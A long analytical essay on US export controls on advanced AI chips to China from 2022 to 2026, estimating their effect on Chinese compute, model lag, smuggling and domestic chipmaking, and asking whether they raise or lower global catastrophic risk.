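# Do AI chip export controls on China raise or lower global catastrophic risk?

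## What are the controls, and how could they affect catastrophic risk?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods, software or services to named countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS has rewritten them several times, usually to tighten them and once to loosen them. Since November 2026 they have also applied to Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries.

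Most of the debate about the controls concerns trade and military strength. Fewer people ask whether the controls raise or lower the risk of a global catastrophe, an event that kills or permanently disempowers a large share of humanity. Powerful AI could contribute to such an event through an accident with a system nobody can control, misuse by terrorists or a state, a small group's seizure of power, or a war over who leads in AI. Chip controls could plausibly affect all of these risks, raising some and lowering others.

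### Why AI needs special chips, and who makes them

Training and running a modern AI model both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally designed to draw computer-game images, does thousands at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Nvidia adapted the GPU to AI. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called tensor cores, each of which could multiply two small tables and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. Since the mid-2000s, the speed of Nvidia's best data-center chips at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every year and a half. Their memory has taken more than three years to double in size or speed, which helps explain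 why high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor, has itself become scarce.

All this hardware supplies computing power, or "compute". The amount of compute the largest models need doubles every six to ten months, so a developer of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) has to buy or rent tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs the dominant ones but owns no chip factories, so TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them using processes tailored to Nvidia's designs. AMD, another American designer, had slightly overtaken Nvidia in raw 16-bit speed by 2025, but Del Sozzo and colleagues see no major shift of buyers to AMD, largely because so much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. South Korean and American companies lead in high-bandwidth memory. Chip factories depend on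 tools from a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch firms. The Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuits.

The United States can interrupt this chain without owning it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, software or tools. Nearly every maker of advanced chips uses these, so a chip that a Taiwanese factory produces for a Chinese customer can need an American licence.

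### The rules, 2022 to 2026

Before October 2022, Washington tried to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military while leaving most civilian buyers alone, but the two were hard to tell apart. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from October 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", a deliberate removal of barriers between civilian and defence industry, had weakened any control that depended on the seller knowing the end use. The new rule therefore covered the whole country. Sellers needed a licence for advanced chips and the computers containing them, for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and for a range of chipmaking tools. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips. Officials would review most applications under a presumption of denial, but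 would judge tool shipments to American-owned and allied-owned factories in China case by case.

A week later, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by Stephen Clare (writing as poppinfresh, 2022), summarised an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen identified four chokepoints: the best chips, the software for designing chips, the tools for making them, and the components inside those tools. Restricting each one blocks a way around another. A country that cannot buy the best chips may try to design its own, but it needs the software to do so. If it makes do with older software, it still needs the tools to make the chips, and if it tries to build those tools, it needs the components.

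BIS had to define "advanced" with a number. The measure it settled on, total processing performance or TPP, is

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

where MAC_TOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can in theory perform, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. But the 2022 rule caught a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, close copies of its banned chips with slower connections.

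The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) closed this gap. It dropped connection speed as a criterion and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as for weaker chips with a high TPP for their area, which buyers might otherwise have used in larger numbers. It also extended the licence requirement to many countries through which chips might travel to China, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operated. A companion rule added more chipmaking tools. Some commenters had complained that the 2022 rule was hasty; officials replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign goods, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. The bureau answered only that it shared the concern and meant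 to keep the controls as focused as possible.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted the inputs to chip production. It restricted high-bandwidth memory above a certain speed for its area, a limit that Del Sozzo and colleagues read as allowing HBM2 and generally blocking newer generations. It also extended its jurisdiction over tools made in other countries with American technology, and added Chinese factories and toolmakers to the Entity List, a register of organisations to which sellers may not ship controlled goods without a licence. BIS justified the measures by citing China's effort, "for decades", to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

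BIS's next rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was a worldwide licensing scheme called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three tiers: 18 allies faced no limits, about 120 countries faced caps on the number of chips they could import, and adversaries such as China and Russia could import none. The scheme also covered the weights of advanced models (the trained numbers that make up a model) and set security requirements for storing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce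 the rule.

This left exporters unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied, because the diffusion rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. Exporters asked BIS, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied in full (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026).

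By then BIS had loosened the controls at another point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from January 15, 2026, ended the presumption of denial for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the best. Officials now judge applications to ship such chips from the United States to China case by case, if the seller meets a list of conditions:

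- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States, so that one H200 may go to China for every two that stay.
- Sales to China may not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

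When Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025, it also required a payment to the government of 25% of the sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, a weakened chip designed for export, but only 3.54 times that of the H200. With H200 sales allowed, a Chinese buyer could also get about twice as much performance per dollar as before. These ratios compare individual chips and leave out memory. They also assume that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells anything comparable, so they measure what the law allows, which may differ from what Chinese developers have.

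The newest rule concerns renting chips remotely. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in, say, Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this option to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS held that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this view in 2014, before anyone was training large models on rented chips.

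The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that freedom considerably. A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows the center will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H200s or a little over 200 of the best chips of 2025. Officials will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American, and formally repeals the diffusion rule.

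BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The 90-day period that many summaries mention applies only to data centers that were already serving such customers before publication, which must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue doing so. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that gaps remain, including that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. It also documents large-scale smuggling.

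### What the government wants from the controls

Officials have given much the same reasons for the controls throughout. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. In 2024 it added that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. When the January 2026 rule loosened the controls, officials spoke of keeping American technological superiority. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the remote-access rule as a way to "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

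Some of this overlaps with catastrophic risk, most clearly the worry about non-experts. But these aims mainly concern the position of the United States relative to China, and a policy can achieve them while making the world less safe. For example, the controls could preserve an American lead but do nothing to prevent an accident, because American companies feel that China is close behind and use none of the lead to be more careful. The controls could also fail to achieve their aims and still reduce the risk, if they caused a year's delay that safety researchers used well.

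Allen saw the 2022 rule as a sign that the Biden administration believed "the hype about the transformative potential of AI". Charles He, commenting under Clare's post, thought this was misleading because almost everyone in business and government believed that AI was the future in some ordinary commercial sense. The published reasons for the rule fit Charles He's reading better, since they present AI as an aid to weapons design, military planning and surveillance, which is a different concern from people losing control of AI.

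### The routes by which the controls could matter

Clare put the question of catastrophic risk within days of the first rule, and left it open. He asked whether the drag on Chinese AI would last years or decades, whether it would make war more likely, and whether it would spoil cooperation on other dangers such as pandemics. His commenters added the number of developers, the signal to Beijing that a race was on, and the loss of future influence over Chinese AI. With the later debate about home-grown chips (those designed and made in China without controlled foreign supply), these give the following routes:

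- If Chinese developers reach dangerous capabilities later, and later release them as open-weight models that anyone can download and modify, the world has longer to prepare, and risk falls.
- If fewer organisations can afford to build frontier AI, there are fewer chances for one of them to be reckless, and risk falls so long as those that remain are reasonably careful.
- If Beijing takes the controls as proof that AI will decide who holds power, both countries may spend more and test less, and risk rises.
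- If the controls convince Chinese leaders that Washington means to hold their country down, they may refuse to cooperate on safety, and risk rises.
- If China still wants American chips, Washington can offer them in return for safety commitments, which lowers risk for as long as the wanting lasts.
- If the controls drive China to build a complete chip industry of its own, other governments lose the means to count or cut off its compute under a later agreement, and risk rises.
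- If China can no longer buy the chips that Taiwan makes, it has less to lose from a war that would destroy the factories, and risk rises.

Several of these claims are disputed. On war, Clare noted that the evidence that trade keeps the peace is "surprisingly mixed", and that the controls might even prevent a conflict if the danger is greatest when a rising power overtakes the leader and the controls delay that moment. On slower spread, a commenter, aogara, assumed that delaying China was good because China "more or less does not care" about existential risk from AI. Another commenter, ofer, asked for evidence and pointed to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's 2019 principles, which called for research into the risks of superintelligence and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

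Aogara also noted that the benefits of delay come soon, while those of influence over Chinese AI come later, so someone who expects powerful AI to take decades should worry more about losing that influence. One commenter, Sharmake, judged the policy bad overall, in both the short and the long run, arguing that whether anyone can make AI do what people want matters more than whether American or Chinese values guide it. Thomas Kwa replied that the number of developers, their care and competence, and the chance of conflict all affect whether people can make AI do what they want. He said these factors push in opposite directions but did not estimate their net effect.

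### Compared with what?

To say that the controls raise or lower risk is to compare two worlds:

effect = P(catastrophe with the controls) − P(catastrophe without them)

To judge the controls' effect, one has to compare the present world with the counterfactual, what would have happened had Washington not acted, which must be reconstructed from evidence and guesswork. The world of September 2022, before the controls, is a poor substitute. China's chip industry has grown since then, but some of that growth would have come anyway because, as BIS itself wrote, Chinese leaders had been pursuing self-sufficiency for decades. Trade was not free then either, since Washington already blocked advanced chips for the Chinese military.

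The controls can affect catastrophic risk through each route only if they change something, such as the number of chips in Chinese data centers, and that change alters the chance of a catastrophe. Even halving China's compute would barely change the risk of an accident if the accident was going to happen at a U.S. lab regardless.

Whether the United States should have imposed the controls in 2022 is a separate question from whether it should lift them now. Chinese firms have already built factories in response, and Chinese officials have already drawn conclusions about American intentions. Lifting the controls would not reverse either effect, but it would let China buy the chips. Someone could therefore consistently think that imposing the controls was a mistake and that lifting them now would be a worse one.

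The controls are several policies, which may affect risk in different directions. Refusing to sell finished chips cuts China's compute at once, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Refusing to sell chipmaking tools works more slowly, but it keeps those chipmakers from meeting the demand. One could therefore favour strict limits on tools and generous sales of chips, in the hope of keeping China dependent on foreign chips. A rented chip is as useful to a Chinese developer as a bought one, but it stays in a building where another government can inspect it or switch it off. The November 2026 rule denies Chinese companies rented compute, but it also gives up some of that control. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much compute those companies can find elsewhere.

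## How much have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from Gregory Allen's think tank, CSIS, argues that the controls should be judged by the gap in compute between the United States and China, because the health of China's chip industry matters only as a means to AI. Researchers can estimate that gap, though a large part of China's compute arrived illegally or is in other countries. It is harder to estimate how far Chinese models are behind American ones, and harder still to estimate how far behind they would be without the controls.

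### How much compute China has

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, a former Nvidia flagship. The unit doesn't account for memory, so it overstates the performance of chips that calculate quickly but move data slowly.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, draws mainly on customs records and puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives China a smaller share, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips by computing power at the end of 2025, and that share falling. That count follows purchases and leaves out smuggled chips, which explains much of the difference. Epoch's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that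 smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's stock.

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of estimates from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, includes them. One analyst added up legal shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rentals and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million. The colleague already knew the first figure and admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the match adds less confidence than two independent estimates would. About 20 million H100-equivalents have gone on sale worldwide since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, so 2.7 million would be about 13% of the total.

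These totals don't show how thinly China's chips are spread. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The controls are also only part of the reason for the gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

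### How far behind the models are

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported by the online dashboard *US vs China*, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the gap has closed. The older figure is a range, while the newer one is a single number that draws on Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. When both answers are good, users may not notice which model could handle harder tasks.

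Percentage points also don't measure how many months Chinese models are behind. Epoch AI estimated this at the start of 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. For each Chinese release, it calculated how much earlier an American model had reached the same score. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

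Both methods measure test scores. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a blog post by Strange Loop Canon, says that products built on the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi lag further behind American products than the models lag behind American models. If so, test scores understate the lag that users experience.

Even with that allowance, seven months is less than the compute figures suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Alexander drew this rule of thumb largely from private conversations. It may be too low, because if the compute behind the largest models doubles every six to ten months, a tenfold increase takes 20 to 33 months. Either China has more usable compute than the counts suggest, or its developers get more from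 each chip, or they can catch up in a way that does not depend on chips.

### Where "31 times" comes from

Alexander's post also said that export policy could reduce the American compute advantage from 30 times to 1.7 times. Both figures come from a 2025 study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* examines what would happen if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. The figures compare the compute each country would add during 2026, not their total compute.

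The sums need only three inputs, with compute counted in B300-equivalents. American companies would produce 6.89 million in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. Of the American chips that did not go to China, buyers in the United States would take 75% and buyers in partner countries the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage is therefore

0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 0.167 million ≈ 31

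For the low figure, the institute supposed that China would buy 45% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia accounts for about 63% of American production, so China would get 28% of the total, or 1.95 million. If factories cannot make any more chips, every one that goes to China is one that someone else does without. The United States then adds 0.75 × (6.89 − 1.95) = 3.70 million and China adds 0.167 + 1.95 = 2.12 million, a ratio of 1.7. The same method gives the institute's other results for a fixed supply:

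| What happens in 2026 | US adds (millions) | China adds (millions) | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 5.17 | 0.17 | 31 |
| No sales, but smugglers take 4% of American chips | 4.96 | 0.44 | 11.2 |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its output | 4.32 | 1.30 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its output | 3.70 | 2.12 | 1.7 |
| All American chipmakers sell China 45% | 2.84 | 3.27 | 0.9 |

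The 1.7 assumes a fixed supply of chips. If factories could expand to meet Chinese demand, American buyers would lose nothing, and the 1.7 would become 2.4. A fixed supply looks like the better assumption for 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, found that chip production had become a limit on data center construction.

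The sales shares are less certain. The institute based the 26% on China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, and the 45% on an analogy with Chinese factories' stockpiling of foreign chipmaking tools in 2024. The figure of 31 assumes that no chips cross the border into China. Alexander himself pointed out that smuggling just 4% of American chips cuts the advantage by almost two-thirds, because China's own output is so small.

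Neither extreme came about. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that the Trump administration decided not to sell Blackwell chips such as the B30A but allowed sales of the older H200. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the new policy would let China buy just under a million H200s. But Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November, equivalent to about 11,000 B300s, too few to matter. If the Institute for Progress' forecasts of production and smuggling were about right, the year resembled the second row of the table, and the United States added about 11 times as much compute as China, not counting rented chips.

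### Are chips the bottleneck?

Chinese developers say the controls have slowed them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called getting more chips his biggest barrier, according to Strange Loop Canon, and the Institute for Progress reports that Chinese technology firms repeatedly name the chip shortage as the main limit on developing and deploying AI. Their spending supports this, though executives may also find it convenient to blame a foreign government for late products. Smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and few companies would pay that, and take the legal risk, for something they could do without. Blablová and Rahman write in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still rely mainly on Nvidia, despite pressure to buy Chinese chips.

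Some Chinese models may also be delayed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, may not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, may wait 12 months or longer between major releases instead of about six. These possible delays were reported within weeks of the remote-access rule, and a model can be late for many reasons. If Moonshot's releases do slow that much, it will be the clearest effect of the controls on a leading Chinese developer so far.

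However, Chinese regulators restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, which suggests that Beijing was not desperate for compute. The Institute for Progress suggested that Beijing wanted either to secure customers for Chinese chipmakers or to hold out for a better chip, and predicted that the restrictions would not last. The restrictions now cause some of the shortage that Chinese developers complain about, so lifting the American controls would not necessarily end it.

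### How many chips get through

The largest estimate of smuggling, by Nanos and colleagues at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. A court case allows a rough conversion to H100-equivalents. US prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI counts these as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Grunewald says they would need over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts is up to 2 million H100-equivalents, three times Epoch's central estimate for the end of 2025. Shipments during 2026 could account for part of the difference. SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources and sells its detailed data, so outsiders can check only the part of its estimate based on trade statistics.

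Trade records offer suggestive evidence of smuggling. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records leaving for China. The ratio alone proves little, as Nanos and colleagues explain, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it is going next. A Taiwanese server that stops in Malaysia therefore counts only in China's figure. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much. The average rose sharply in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues put the value of these servers for that year at $11 billion or more. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a similar gap in earlier records. For 2024 and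 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Epoch made its own estimate in two ways, neither using trade data. First, it added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and guessed how much had gone undetected. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a rate based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. After a discount for false or overstated allegations, this gave 530,000. Second, it used the number of sellers in China and the amounts they handle, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate is the 660,000 already mentioned, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggling supplied about a third of all the compute in China. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024,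 close to Epoch's figure for that year, but the two estimates are not independent because Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model.

The amount of rented compute is even less certain, because cloud companies do not publish what their Chinese customers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is close to the most that could be available after American labs take their share. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that a US agency began mapping these rentals in August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Grunewald judges that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba and others, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. That is over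 three times the number of H200s that have since entered China under licence. Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first such acknowledgement. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.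 His admission settles whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't narrow the estimates of its size.

The flow may already be shrinking. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, since the November rule, Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

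Some critics of the controls think they have backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use limited hardware more efficiently. The usual example is DeepSeek, whose open-weight models came close to the American frontier at a far lower price. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data (training text written by another model). It concludes that laboratories under the controls are "adapting around hardware constraints rather than being inhibited by them".

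Chip scarcity could have cancelled out the controls only if Chinese developers got more capability from each unit of compute than American developers did at the same date. A low reported cost doesn't show that they did, because techniques improve everywhere, making any new model cheaper to build than an equally good one was a year earlier. The cost of a final training run also leaves out the experiments that came before it. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese models are no more compute-efficient than American ones, and that most claims that they are come from miscounting chips. The Institute for Progress says only that DeepSeek matched the efficiency of its American competitors.

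The argument also requires that scarcity caused the savings. Alexander doubts it, because researchers in both countries were already looking for savings as hard as they could. An American lab that halves the cost of training can train a model twice as large. He adds that anyone who believes a chip shortage strengthens a country's developers ought to welcome safety rules that would leave American companies with fewer chips, and he has not met anyone who does. People who make the argument could be inconsistent and still be right. But Liang, who runs the laboratory usually cited, wants more chips, and Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

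The chip shortage may well have pushed DeepSeek's engineers to find particular savings, such as using less memory. But because DeepSeek publishes its models, American developers can adopt the same methods and run them on many more chips. Efficiency helps explain how Chinese laboratories remain competitive, but it gives little reason to think the controls have sped up their progress.

### Learning from American models

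Copying better explains the narrow gap. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves compute because most of the compute needed for a new ability goes into finding it. The leading developer may run thousands of failed experiments and let its model attempt a problem many times before it succeeds. The finished answer contains the successful reasoning without the failures, and a follower can train on it directly.

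*China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (International Business Times, 2026) describes this practice as a new challenge to the chip controls and reports US officials' warnings that some forms of it could violate intellectual property protections. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using their models' outputs to train other models, according to EconoTimes.

Distillation makes the lag in months depend less on compute. A follower that trains on the leader's answers will tend to trail by the time it takes to collect them and train on them, whether it has a third of the leader's compute or a tenth. The controls could therefore cut China's compute severely but barely change the benchmark gap. The gap would widen if American companies blocked the copying or stopped releasing their best models. Distillation also cannot take a follower past the model it learns from, and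 the follower still needs chips to run the resulting model. A developer with few chips can serve fewer users, spend less computation on each problem, and run fewer AI agents on its own research. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much copying has narrowed the gap.

### How long is the delay?

The lag behind the United States is not the same as the delay the controls have caused, since Chinese developers had less money and would probably have trailed anyway. A rough estimate of the delay can start from the table above. With smuggling but no legal sales, China adds 0.44 million B300-equivalents in 2026. Had Nvidia kept its old 26% share of sales in China, the figure would have been 1.30 million, so the controls cut China's new compute by a factor of about 2.9. If a tenfold difference is worth 12 to 24 months, as Alexander supposes, then

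delay ≈ log₁₀(2.9) × (12 to 24 months) ≈ 6 to 11 months

Other assumptions change the estimate considerably. If China had bought 45% of Nvidia's chips, the factor would be 4.8 and the delay 8 to 16 months. If rented chips add as much to China's compute as smuggled ones do, the factor drops to 1.8 and the delay to 3 to 6 months. The slower conversion, based on how quickly training compute grows, would lengthen all of these delays by about half. But China's measured lag has averaged seven months, so the controls can have caused a longer delay than that only if China would otherwise have been ahead.

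Three to twelve months is therefore a reasonable range for how far the controls delay the best Chinese models as of late 2026, and the middle of the range is more likely than either end. This estimate rests on a think tank's production forecasts, a blogger's rule of thumb and a guess about rented compute. The delay could grow in 2027 if the remote-access rule holds. The controls have a larger effect on how much AI China can run, because copying does not offset it. On the same assumptions, they left China with between a fifth and a little over half of the new compute it would otherwise have added in 2026.

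## Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

China's loss of compute may be temporary if the controls have also led it to make its own chips sooner than it otherwise would have. Critics believe they have, because the controls removed Nvidia from a market that Chinese chipmakers could not win on their own. Defenders reply that the Chinese government set out to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and would have continued without the controls. Both claims can be true, and the net effect depends on how much the controls sped up China's existing effort and how much they slowed it by denying Chinese factories the tools they needed.

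### A market without Nvidia

Chip designers need customers, whose payments fund the next design and whose programmers find faults in the chip and its software. Before the controls, Chinese designers struggled to attract them, because Chinese internet companies could buy faster chips from Nvidia, along with the CUDA software their programmers already knew. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls have created a protected market for Huawei, Cambricon and Biren, bringing them more customers than subsidies alone could. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes a similar case for selling China more chips, but it also assumes that AI progress had levelled off, which the rest of 2026 disproved.

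Sales and production forecasts fit the argument. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, largely on orders it already has, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Cambricon, a smaller designer, could receive 300,000 to 350,000 chips from its manufacturer in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027, according to JP Morgan estimates in 3dtested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Forecasts of the home-grown share of the Chinese market vary. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives a forecast of about half of high-end sales in 2026, while analysts in its *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* suggest 90%.

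Even with a large share of China's legal AI chip market, Chinese chipmakers may sell few chips, because the controls have kept that market small. They also compete with smuggled chips, which official sales figures leave out. Those chips, nearly all from Nvidia, made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

Castellano's $70 billion is the list price of six million Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese customers wanted. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) describes what appear to be the same orders. They were for the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that cost about $11,400 and complied with the export rules. Nvidia has warned that it may fill only 5% to 10% of the requests because it cannot make enough cards. The unmet demand therefore reflects a shortage of factory capacity as well as American law. The $70 billion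 may also overstate demand, since customers who expect to receive a tenth of what they request have a reason to request more.

### Beijing's plans before and after 2022

In 2014 the Chinese government created a national fund to invest in chip companies and raised about 139 billion yuan for its first phase. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that gave chips a high priority, and planners hoped that within ten years China would make 70% of the chips it used. A second phase of the fund, worth about 204 billion yuan, followed in 2019. The Five-Year Plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 both made technological self-reliance a national priority, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. Huawei launched the Ascend 910, a chip for training AI models, in 2019.

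But American pressure began before 2022. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, so some of the urgency in Chinese policy by 2021 was already a response to American restrictions. The early programmes are therefore good evidence that the October 2022 rule did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, but weaker evidence that American restrictions as a whole made little difference to it.

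Spending rose again after 2022. A third phase of the fund, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, according to *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an anonymous website on Chinese chips. That is about as much as the first two phases together. The third phase is 69% larger than the second, but the second was already 47% larger than the first, so the controls account for at most part of the increase.

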